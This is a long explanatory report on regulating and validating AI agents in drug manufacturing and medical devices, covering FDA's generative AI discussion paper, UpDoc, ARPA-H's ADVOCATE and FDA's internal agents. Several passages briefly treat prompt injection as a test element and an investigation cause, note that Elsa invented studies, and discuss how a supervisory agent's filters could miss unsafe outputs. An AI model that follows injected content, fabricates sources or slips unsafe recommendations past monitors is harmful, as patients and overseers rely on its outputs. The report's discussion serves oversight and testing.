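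In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, Kayla Britt of Britt Biocomputing gives the example of an agent that checks completed batch records and reports only the exceptions. The agent compares a result with a current, approved document for the wrong strength of the product. The result is within that strength's limit, so the agent reports nothing, and the quality staff approve the record. Writing "the agent missed an out-of-limit result" in the investigation report would not explain why the failure happened.

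Before changing anything, investigators should pause the agent and save the log, the documents it read and the exact version in use. They can then rerun the case, say 20 times. If the agent picks the wrong document every time, something specific is probably broken. If it picks the right one every time, the failure may be occasional, since an error that occurs in 5% of runs has only a 64% chance of appearing in 20 reruns. They also can't rule out a fault that appears under other conditions.

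Next, investigators can replace one part at a time. If the agent gets the answer right when given the correct document, the problem is in how it finds documents. Britt wants investigators to consider the model, the software around it and the people who review its work. The cause may also be an earlier error in the data the agent was given. If a clerk had filed the document under the wrong strength, the agent's search would have worked properly, and retraining or replacing the model would not fix the problem.

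Some failures may have no single correctable cause. Britt uses the term *intrinsic variation* for what remains after investigators have ruled out specific defects, and compares it to the normal variation in a manufacturing process. To recognise it, a company needs to know how often the agent made each type of error when it was working normally.

After a small validation study, investigators can have difficulty telling a new fault from one that was already present during validation. Suppose the agent chose the wrong document in three of 300 validation runs, or 1%, and then in six of its next 200 reviews. If the true error rate were 1%, six or more errors in 200 reviews would occur only about 1.6% of the time, so the company should suspect that something has changed. But three errors in 300 runs are also compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, and at 2.9%, six errors in 200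 would be normal.

Investigators could also use "intrinsic variation" as a convenient reason to close a case. Even if nobody can find a defect in the model, the factory can often prevent the harm by other means. In Britt's example, ordinary software could read the strength from the batch record and give the agent only the matching document.

The investigators also have to find out which other records the error affected. A good log makes this much quicker than with a human reviewer, who may not remember which document they had open. The factory can search for every review in which the agent opened the wrong document and have people check those batches again. If the cause was a prompt injection, the same kind of search will find every run in which the agent read the hostile file.

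### How much should the factory keep?

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. If the agent takes 20 steps per deviation and the log keeps 200 kilobytes of text per step, each deviation will take up 4 megabytes. The factory's 150 deviations a year would need 600 megabytes, which would fit on an inexpensive memory stick. A company with 10,000 deviations would need about 40 gigabytes.

Reading 3,000 log entries a year at two minutes each would take 100 hours, most of it spent on routine steps. The draft annex states that reviewing every entry may not be effective and calls for targeted reviews based on risk, by people who were not directly involved in the work. It also encourages companies to use software to help. Reviewers at the tablet factory could read every entry that shows a failed step, a blocked request or a change to a record, plus a random sample of the others. Under the draft, they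 would normally do this before the batch goes on sale.

Privacy is a stronger argument against keeping everything. A full log copies whatever the agent reads, which may include technicians' names or, in a system for side-effect reports, details of patients' illnesses. The log can become a second database that is more revealing than the original and less well protected. For an agent that analyses diseases and treatments, Burugupalli and colleagues include a control that masks patient information before the model receives it, which would also keep that information out of the model's part of the log. The gateway should also remove passwords and keys.

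If the original records are secure and nobody can overwrite them, the log can store a document's number and version instead of another copy. This saves space and protects privacy, but if someone later deletes the original, investigators won't be able to see what the agent saw.

Part 11 requires companies to keep an audit trail for at least as long as the record it concerns, but it doesn't specify whether the trail includes an agent's search results and draft plans. For any deviation that influenced the release of a batch, the factory should keep them as long as the batch record. A complaint about a tablet can arrive years after the batch was made, and if the factory had deleted the search results after a few months, nobody could tell whether the agent had overlooked the press's earlier faults.

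## What applies when the agent is itself a medical device?

An agent that diagnoses or treats patients may itself be a medical device, in which case its maker usually needs FDA authorisation before selling it. The FDA has no special rules for devices that use generative AI, but in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how it might assess them. It has also cleared an insulin device that uses fixed rules to calculate doses and, according to its maker, has patients talk to a language model.

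### When the agent is the product

The tablet-factory agent helps make a product. The factory must validate the agent but doesn't need the FDA's permission to use it. If a company put the same language model into an app that told patients how many tablets to take, the app would probably be a medical device because its purpose would be medical.

The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to its discussion paper, as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical AI authorised. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), agents for clinical paperwork, care coordination or patient outreach may fall outside the FDA's authority, but an agent that controls another medical device or takes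 clinically significant action could fall within it.

If an agent books appointments and also adjusts a patient's medicines, the second function could be a device even if the first is not.

### What the FDA published

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper contains 26 questions. It is neither final nor draft guidance, and it proposes no policy change. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

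The FDA starts from the view that it cannot test these devices like older software. It thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testers to cover a representative sample, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. The main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case and authorised its first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020.

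### Independence and consequences

The FDA suggests judging each function on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. At the lowest level of independence, the software only gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease. At the next level it directs a person to do something, then come software that acts under a clinician's supervision and, at the highest level, software that acts alone.

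Innolitics reports these examples from the paper:

| What the software does | Lower consequences if wrong | Higher consequences if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

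Software that only gives advice can therefore still be high-risk. The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. Answers can also become more directive during a conversation, and the FDA would look at where realistic conversations end up. The risk may be higher when patients use the software than when clinicians do, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily would also count as an error, because otherwise an app could avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone.

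Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the scales resemble the usual method of judging device risk by the probability and severity of harm. But an agent's independence is a poor substitute for the probability of harm. Suppose a supervised agent is wrong 2% of the time and the clinician catches half its errors, so that 1% of its decisions reach patients with an error. An autonomous agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time would do less harm, despite scoring higher for independence. The FDA would still need to know how often each device is wrong and how often its users notice.

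The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports using two scales but wants clearer criteria for placing a device on them. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that if a small difference in placement greatly changes the evidence required, companies will design products around the boundaries. The Chamber also objects to treating every function for patients as higher risk. An app that lists questions for a patient's next appointment is safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine, and the Chamber is right that the scales should reflect this.

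According to Covington, a larger gap is that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. A company can therefore place its agent on the grid and still not know what to submit.

### Ten things to test

The FDA proposes to assess these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Examiners test a doctor on a range of skills, not on every possible patient, and the doctor then works under supervision. A device would first go through *benchmarking*, a large number of tests outside clinical care, and then *clinical confirmation* in realistic or real conditions. The company would test the finished device, not just the underlying model.

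The paper has ten benchmarking elements, and a company would use those that suit its device's purpose and risk. The table simplifies Innolitics' account of them.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Prompt escalation as a patient gets worse; no false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to prompt injection and emotional manipulation, without refusing proper requests |
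| Safety | Knowing its limits | No false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions; no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; correct units; implausible values noticed |
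| Clinical skill | Communication | Language the patient understands; no coercion or encouragement to over-trust the device |
| Reliability | Consistency | Similar results with repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations |
| Reliability | Performance across groups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agents | Agentic competencies | Plans within safety limits; tool errors recognised; a human checkpoint before any irreversible action |

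Suppose an agent raises the dose of a heart medicine, sends the prescription to a pharmacy and books a blood test to check for harm. If the booking fails and the agent doesn't notice, the patient takes the higher dose without the check. A test of the dose calculation alone would miss this. A tester could make the booking system fail on purpose and see whether the agent holds back the prescription or alerts a clinician.

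The FDA has no separate framework for agents. It asks whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they take several steps, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to intervene. It also asks how chains of related actions should affect the standard a device must meet.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of each task a device should perform, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. In practice the two approaches may not differ much, since the FDA would match the competency elements to the device's use. But the Chamber has identified a weakness in the comparison with doctors. A doctor who can calculate a difficult dose can almost certainly calculate an easy one, whereas a language model's failures can be less predictable, so an examiner can infer less from a model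 passing a sample of tests.

The FDA also mentions that public test sets can suffer from contamination, where test questions get into the training data, and saturation, where so many models score near the top that the test no longer separates them. Independent organisations might maintain private test sets instead, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A language model could also mark the answers, but the FDA would expect it, like a human expert, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

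### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in clinical use. The FDA therefore lists five ways to confirm the results, which Innolitics presents in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Run the device on information from past patients.
2. Run it during real care but hide its outputs from staff and patients (*shadow deployment*).
3. Have trained actors play patients.
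4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Study patients prospectively, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. Shadow deployment is safe because nobody acts on the output, but for the same reason it can't show whether patients would misunderstand the advice. Actors playing patients can reveal some misunderstandings, though they know their health is not at stake.

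Sample size will be a problem for all five because even a large test may include few emergencies, just as a factory has few major deviations. The FDA asks how companies should set sample sizes when there is no single correct answer to score against.

It also suggests comparing a device with either a panel's consensus or the median clinician. The choice could decide whether a device passes, because a panel may catch errors that a typical clinician makes. Lenz's more basic objection is that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

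### Models that belong to someone else

Many device makers will build on a language model from another company and may know little about its training or weaknesses. The FDA asks whether the model's developer could submit confidential information directly to the agency in a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents.

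Hall Render lists what a file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. Several device makers could rely on the same file instead of repeating the work. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

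Because the file would be confidential, the device maker might not know to test for a problem that the FDA's reviewers would know to ask about, such as a model often confusing two units of measurement. The developer should at least tell its customers about failures that could affect patients. The FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers might take part to attract medical customers.

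The agency also asks how a device maker should detect and assess changes made by the model's developer. The maker could regularly repeat the original benchmarks, much as the tablet factory could rerun its old cases every week. Depending on the change, the FDA might require anything from an entry in the maker's quality records to prior authorisation. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but a maker would struggle to describe in advance how another company will change the model.

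### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In Question 18, which may matter most to companies, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for a gradual decline in performance.

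Innolitics has campaigned for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study done before sale measures one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Studies also cost money before a company has any revenue, and can bankrupt it. Innolitics sells these services to device makers and would benefit from the change, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound.

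Lenz is more doubtful. FDA guidance has offered a similar trade for other devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. The proposed controls after sale may need new legal powers. Existing quality rules require new checks when a company changes a device's design, but a generative AI device may get worse without any deliberate change.

The American Hospital Association argued in separate comments to the FDA, covered by 24x7, that some risks of AI devices may emerge only after deployment and that monitoring still has gaps. Risks that emerge late would justify more monitoring, but the gaps are a reason not to rely on it yet.

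Monitoring also takes time to find rare errors, and patients are at risk until it does. Suppose an app has 20,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review 300 random conversations a month, they have a 26% chance each month of seeing a dangerous one. On average they would need nearly four months to see one, by which time the app would have given dangerous advice nearly 80 times. A benchmark of 3,000 similar conversations before sale would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

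The benchmark would help only if its conversations resembled real ones. If the test patients always give complete answers, but the app fails when frightened patients leave out many of the facts, the company may not find out until after launch.

The best argument for the trade therefore supports only a limited version of it. Benchmarks are cheap enough that companies should run them in full before sale. The FDA could reasonably let a company finish some of its clinical study after sales begin if errors would do little lasting harm and the company starts with a small number of patients. An agent that can start stroke treatment on its own should not qualify.

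The FDA also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide the work of monitoring, and whether "supervisory agents" could do part of it. It recognises that these agents would need evaluation too.

The docket drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to take controls after sale into account when deciding what a device needs, and asks the agency to show when shadow deployment would provide good enough evidence.

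### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

News reports disagree about whether the FDA has cleared any device that uses generative AI. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* (early 2026) reported that the FDA had approved only predictive AI. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on 25 June the company UpDoc had announced clearance of what it called the first software device with patient-facing language models.

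The FDA (2025) cleared the UpDoc software on 23 December 2025 under number K253281, for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood sugar target and rules for adjusting the dose. Patients can report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the software uses the clinician's rules to calculate the next dose.

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The 510(k) route lets a company sell a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin calculator called d-Nav. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical study.

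The clearance letter, its attachments and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describe a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate "Clinical Service". None of them mentions a language model or generative AI. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the consultancy Innolitics connects these records with an UpDoc patent in which a language model conducts the conversation and a clinical algorithm sets the dose. It assumes that the June announcement referred to the December clearance.

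The FDA has most likely cleared a device that contains a language model, but has not authorised that model to choose a treatment. Evidence for the language model comes from UpDoc and its patent, and the FDA is the source for the fixed dosing rules. Fierce Healthcare published its report before UpDoc's announcement. MedTech Dive's statement is harder to reconcile with UpDoc's account, unless MedTech Dive meant that the regulated function, calculating the dose, did not use generative AI.

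Even with fixed rules, the software can misrecord what a patient says. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, it could raise the dose even though the true reading was within a target range of 80 to 130. UpDoc limits each adjustment to 20% by default, so a 20-unit dose could rise to at most 24 units. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. These safeguards are sensible, but the FDA's summary does not report how often the software records a reading wrongly.

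The FDA also authorised a change control plan for UpDoc. The company may add new insulins, other ways to enter data, and languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, provided the updated software passes every test and the dosing logic stays deterministic. The plan does not list updating or replacing a language model, so UpDoc would have to assess separately whether such a change needed a new clearance. In its letter, the FDA reminded the company that it must review and approve design changes internally even when they need no new submission.

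UpDoc is therefore a useful precedent for a conversational agent built around fixed medical rules, but a weak one for an agent that makes its own clinical decisions. RAPS reported that at the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI devices, in November 2024, an agency official said these devices could raise new safety questions and require the *De Novo* route. Under that route, the FDA creates a new device category with its own controls.

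### ADVOCATE

In January 2026 the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched ADVOCATE, a programme to develop the first FDA-authorised agent that can provide specialist care for cardiovascular disease directly to patients. The agent's planned tasks include scheduling appointments, recommending diet and physical therapy, and writing and changing prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026).

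ARPA-H has since chosen three teams to build agents for people with heart failure. Atman Health is combining a voice interface that uses language models with a clinical decision engine. Tempus AI is extending its existing patient app. UpDoc is keeping the conversation separate from clinical authority, so a system of rules written by clinicians must validate every action before the agent carries it out. The four-year programme has a budget of $62.7 million.

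Stanford University is building a supervisory agent to monitor other agents after deployment. It will pick out unusual outputs, check them against rules and then use a more powerful agent to audit claims and give reasons that people can inspect. This saves computing power, but if only the outputs flagged by the early filters reach the auditor, an unsafe recommendation that looks ordinary could go undetected.

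False alarms could be a problem too. Suppose the clinical agents make 1,000 recommendations a day, of which five are unsafe. A supervisor that catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise about 24 alarms a day, of which only four would be real. Clinicians handling the alarms might soon start to dismiss them.

Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in health systems. Kaiser plans shadow deployments and randomised trials, which should provide much stronger evidence than UpDoc needed for its insulin device. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the results independently. An outside evaluator is particularly valuable because the FDA, which belongs to the same government department as ARPA-H, is helping to shape the programme and will later judge its products.

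The teams building the patient-facing agents must submit an application to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts. If formal policy takes as long as Covington thinks it might, the FDA may have to decide whether an agent can change a heart patient's prescription before it publishes guidance on testing such agents.

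## What have companies and regulators begun to do?

Drug companies mostly use AI agents and similar tools to search, summarise and draft, and a person decides what to do with the result. The best-documented systems do not change regulated records on their own. The FDA has made agents available to all its staff. European regulators describe simpler tools and are still writing much of their guidance on AI.

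### Systems in use

AstraZeneca's Development Assistant lets employees ask questions about clinical trial data in ordinary language, and several agents work together to find the answers. AWS, which supplies AstraZeneca with cloud services, says the tool began as a proof of concept in mid-2024. Within six months AstraZeneca had a production-ready version that met its requirements for cybersecurity and AI governance.

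DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated summary of a later talk, reports nine agents, 16 data sources and more than 1,000 users in 21 countries. It also gives six weeks as the time from proof of concept to 1,000 users, which conflicts with AWS's account unless the six weeks cover only the rollout. These figures show how fast the assistant spread but not how often its answers are right. If the assistant left one hospital's data out of an answer about side effects, the total might look normal, and only a user who knew the trial well would notice.

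Keeping such an assistant validated could take a lot of work. If each of the 16 data sources changed its format once a year, AstraZeneca would have to consider a retest more than once a month, even if the models and agents stayed the same.

AstraZeneca also has an AI tool for drafting clinical study protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. Deloitte, the consultancy that built it on Anthropic's Claude models, describes a human-in-the-loop arrangement in which the tool helps teams research, draft and refine the text. Protocol drafting suits this arrangement because people already review protocols. An ethics committee and usually a regulator must approve a drug trial before it starts.

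Clario, which collects and manages data for clinical trials, has people check a language model's output partway through setting up a trial's software. HKU SPACE's *Clario streamlines clinical trial software configurations using Amazon Bedrock*, apparently a repost of an AWS article, describes the process. A user enters the trial's code, and the model extracts the information needed for the setup. People review and validate that information before the system generates documents and code from it. If the model reads "every 4 weeks" as "every 14 weeks", a reviewer can correct one line instead of finding the same error in several documents and programs. But the steps are fixed, so this is closer to conventional automation than to an agent that chooses what to do next.

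Eli Lilly applies a language model to deviations, but only to describe groups of them. In the process that Coyne (2026) describes in *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis*, software converts the text of each report into numbers, so that reports with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the reports into groups, and a language model names and describes each group. A quality expert reviews the groups on a dashboard and decides whether any is a real trend that needs action.

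Experts at Lilly checked that the groups matched real trends. That check can show that the trends are real, but not that the tool found all of them. Coyne writes that the tool can replace days of manual work but doesn't give a measurement of the time saved.

The models also refresh automatically on a schedule, which could make trends harder to read. Suppose a group called "labelling errors" contains 18 deviations in March. After a refresh, the algorithm might split them into two groups of nine, and a manager could mistake this for an improvement. Coyne does not describe how Lilly separates a change in the factory from a change in the grouping. Running the old and new models on the same reports would show how much of a change came from the grouping.

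### Pilots and prototypes

A survey by Bain & Company, the investor Bessemer Venture Partners and AWS found that, on average, only 28% of AI pilots reach production. The figure is not specific to agents, and all three organisations profit when companies invest in AI. BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier* describes early agent pilots in medical writing, patient engagement and regulatory work.

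Several companies have tried generative AI on deviation reports. HKU SPACE's *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process* describes the drug maker MSD as still exploring the idea. Arora's *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management* describes a method that uses Microsoft's Copilot. The investigator answers questions, such as what happened and when, and Copilot turns the answers into a report. Copilot can also consult past deviations. Qualified staff must review and approve the text before it becomes part of the official record.

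Arora reports that a contract testing laboratory finished its investigations significantly faster, but gives no figures. The time Copilot saves depends on how much of an investigation is writing. Arora believes that writing, formatting and reviewing take up most of the time, but more than 60% of participants in an ISPE webinar named root cause analysis as the most demanding step. In a 20-hour investigation, halving the writing time would save six hours if writing took 12 hours, but only two if it took four.

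*From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) reports that an agentic workflow cut quality review of batch records from hours to minutes. The workflow turns the records into structured data with named fields, such as weight or temperature. The paper calls this data "validated", which in computing usually means only that the data fits a required format. A format check can reject a word in a field meant for a number, but it may accept 15 milligrams where an operator wrote 1.5.

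### Why companies publish so little

Burugupalli and colleagues write that direct evidence on agents in clinical development and trial operations is limited. They cite a review that found only seven eligible studies of agents in healthcare, most of them exploratory or simulated.

Companies have reasons to disclose little about how their agents perform. Deviation reports reveal what goes wrong in a factory, and Coyne's slides are labeled "Company Confidential" and show invented data instead of Lilly's. A company that published its agent's error rate could expect an inspector to ask which batches the errors affected. In Europe, a company may not want to publicize a use that Annex 22 could soon exclude. Some companies may not know their error rates, particularly if they didn't follow Arora's advice to measure performance before introducing the software.

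Suppliers want publicity, which may explain why they provide so many of the accounts and why those accounts cover speed more than errors.

Researchers can avoid the confidentiality problem by using public data. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a group of agents built to help judge whether a medicine caused a reported side effect, using a standard questionnaire called the Naranjo scale. The study compared MARCA-assisted assessments with those of human experts on 215 reports from the FDA's side-effect database, covering 1,562 pairs of a drug and an event. Because each report supplies about seven pairs, the study provides less evidence than 1,562 separate cases would.

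Outsourced Pharma (2026) describes an audit prototype that uses invented data. Separate agents search past audits, CAPA trends and current regulations. If they disagree, the system shows both sources to a person, who decides. But if the agents agree because they rely on the same outdated procedure, the system alerts nobody. The invented records may also be tidier than a real factory's.

### What suppliers are selling

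AWS has published *A guide to building AI agents in GxP environments*, by de Malliard and three colleagues, with the full text available from HKU SPACE. In the guide, an agent's controls depend on how it is used. An agent that summarises scientific papers is low risk if the summaries are for an internal meeting, medium risk if scientists use them to guide research, and high risk if they support an application for drug approval. A medium-risk agent might need controls on its instructions and at least two ways to detect errors. A high-risk agent might need conventional testing and two ways to correct errors.

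Counting controls is a weak test, because a second control adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. De Malliard and colleagues suggest pausing for human approval when an agent's confidence is low, but an agent can still be confident after a failed search, and then it would not pause.

The guide is more useful on how to divide the work between AWS and the customer. AWS offers fixed model versions and detailed logs, while the customer must set the acceptance criteria, control its own prompts and decide where a person has to approve the agent's actions. Fixed versions would give the tablet factory one of the terms it needs from a supplier. But the guide recommends AWS products for every control, so it is better evidence that a company can buy these controls than that they work.

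### Agents inside the FDA

On 1 December 2025 the FDA made agents available to all its employees for voluntary use. It suggested using them for tasks such as inspections, managing meetings, reviewing products before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The models run in a secure government cloud and are not trained on what staff enter or companies submit. A spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said the agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*.

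The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that the FDA prescribed no official uses for AI agents and encouraged employees to develop and validate their own uses as part of a staff challenge. At a drug company, an employee who built an agent for batch records could not declare it validated and start using it without involving the quality unit. The manufacturing rules do not cover the FDA's office work, but FDA employees who validate their own work can also overlook their mistakes.

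The agents joined Elsa, an AI assistant that the FDA had introduced earlier in 2025 and that more than 70% of staff were using by December. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented research. The FDA also switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. At the tablet factory, such a switch would call for a full retest. Athni does not report what testing the FDA did.

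In May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, which lets staff build custom agents. It also began connecting Elsa to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 separate data sources, so that staff no longer have to upload documents for each chat. The agency says that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would be very hard to do, because if an agent searched 2,000 documents, an expert spending five minutes on each would need about 167 hours to check them. The FDA may mean that experts check only the documents used in an answer, which is feasible but would not reveal relevant documents that the search missed.

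HALO keeps each FDA centre's data separate, according to an official quoted in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026). This separation should limit what an agent working for one centre can reach. Athni still worries that a retrieval error could now spread through a whole review, and that sudden staff cuts could leave too few people to catch it. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May.

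The clearest figure for a benefit comes from office work. Tiffany Branch, an FDA manager, said that AI tools let the agency process freedom of information requests 85% more efficiently. This could mean 85% more requests per hour, which cuts the time per request by 46%, or 85% less time per request, which lets staff handle nearly seven times as many. On the first reading, 20% annual growth in requests would use up the gain in less than three and a half years. Eglovitch reports no error rate, which matters because a mistake could release a company's trade secrets.

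Steven Musser, who oversees food at the FDA, did not see how an inspector could use AI during an inspection, but thought it was good at detecting unusual patterns in imports.

In April the US health secretary said that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. By late July the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. A former FDA official told Bilodeau that it was unclear who led AI across the agency and how it was governed. The FDA has also announced a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's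 term.

Companies looking up the FDA's policies will also find AI called "super intelligence", or SI. The FDA (2026) adopted the new term under an executive order, but its website still uses both terms for the same technology.

### What European regulators plan

In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly published guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development. According to Burugupalli and colleagues, the principles support defining a context of use, matching validation effort to risk, monitoring systems in use and controlling changes. Like the other guidance the team compared, the principles set no minimum requirements for controlling agents. Industry associations welcomed the principles and asked EMA for practical help, such as templates, checklists and examples of validation evidence.

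More detailed guidance is on the way. In June 2026, EMA and the national agencies had these plans, in addition to Annex 22:

| Subject | Next steps |
|---|---|
| Computerised systems in clinical trials | A mature draft of an annex on good clinical practice in late 2026 |
| AI in clinical development | A concept paper for public comment, a workshop in early 2027, and final guidance later that year |
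| AI in drug safety monitoring | A set of questions and answers, with a public consultation in spring 2027 |

The question-and-answer format will let regulators add advice as new cases arise. EMA surveyed regulators and companies on what the questions and answers should cover, and human oversight ranked first in early results. The minutes of the June meeting do not include the number of respondents.

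Several groups are writing documents at once, and these could contradict one another, so in June the regulators agreed to set up a group to coordinate the work. EMA and the FDA are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they planned to publish by the end of 2026. If it defines "static" clearly, it could help settle whether a frozen model that searches a growing database counts as static.

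European regulators use AI in their own work too. The EMA describes tools for finding information, drafting and summarising, and is working on how to validate them. The regulators are also looking at AI that would screen published papers for side effects and pick out the serious reports. These tasks are narrower than those the FDA has suggested for its agents.

The proposed European Biotech Act would require EMA to develop guidance on AI throughout a medicine's life, from early research to monitoring after approval. The European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law in June, but EMA had already decided to begin the work.
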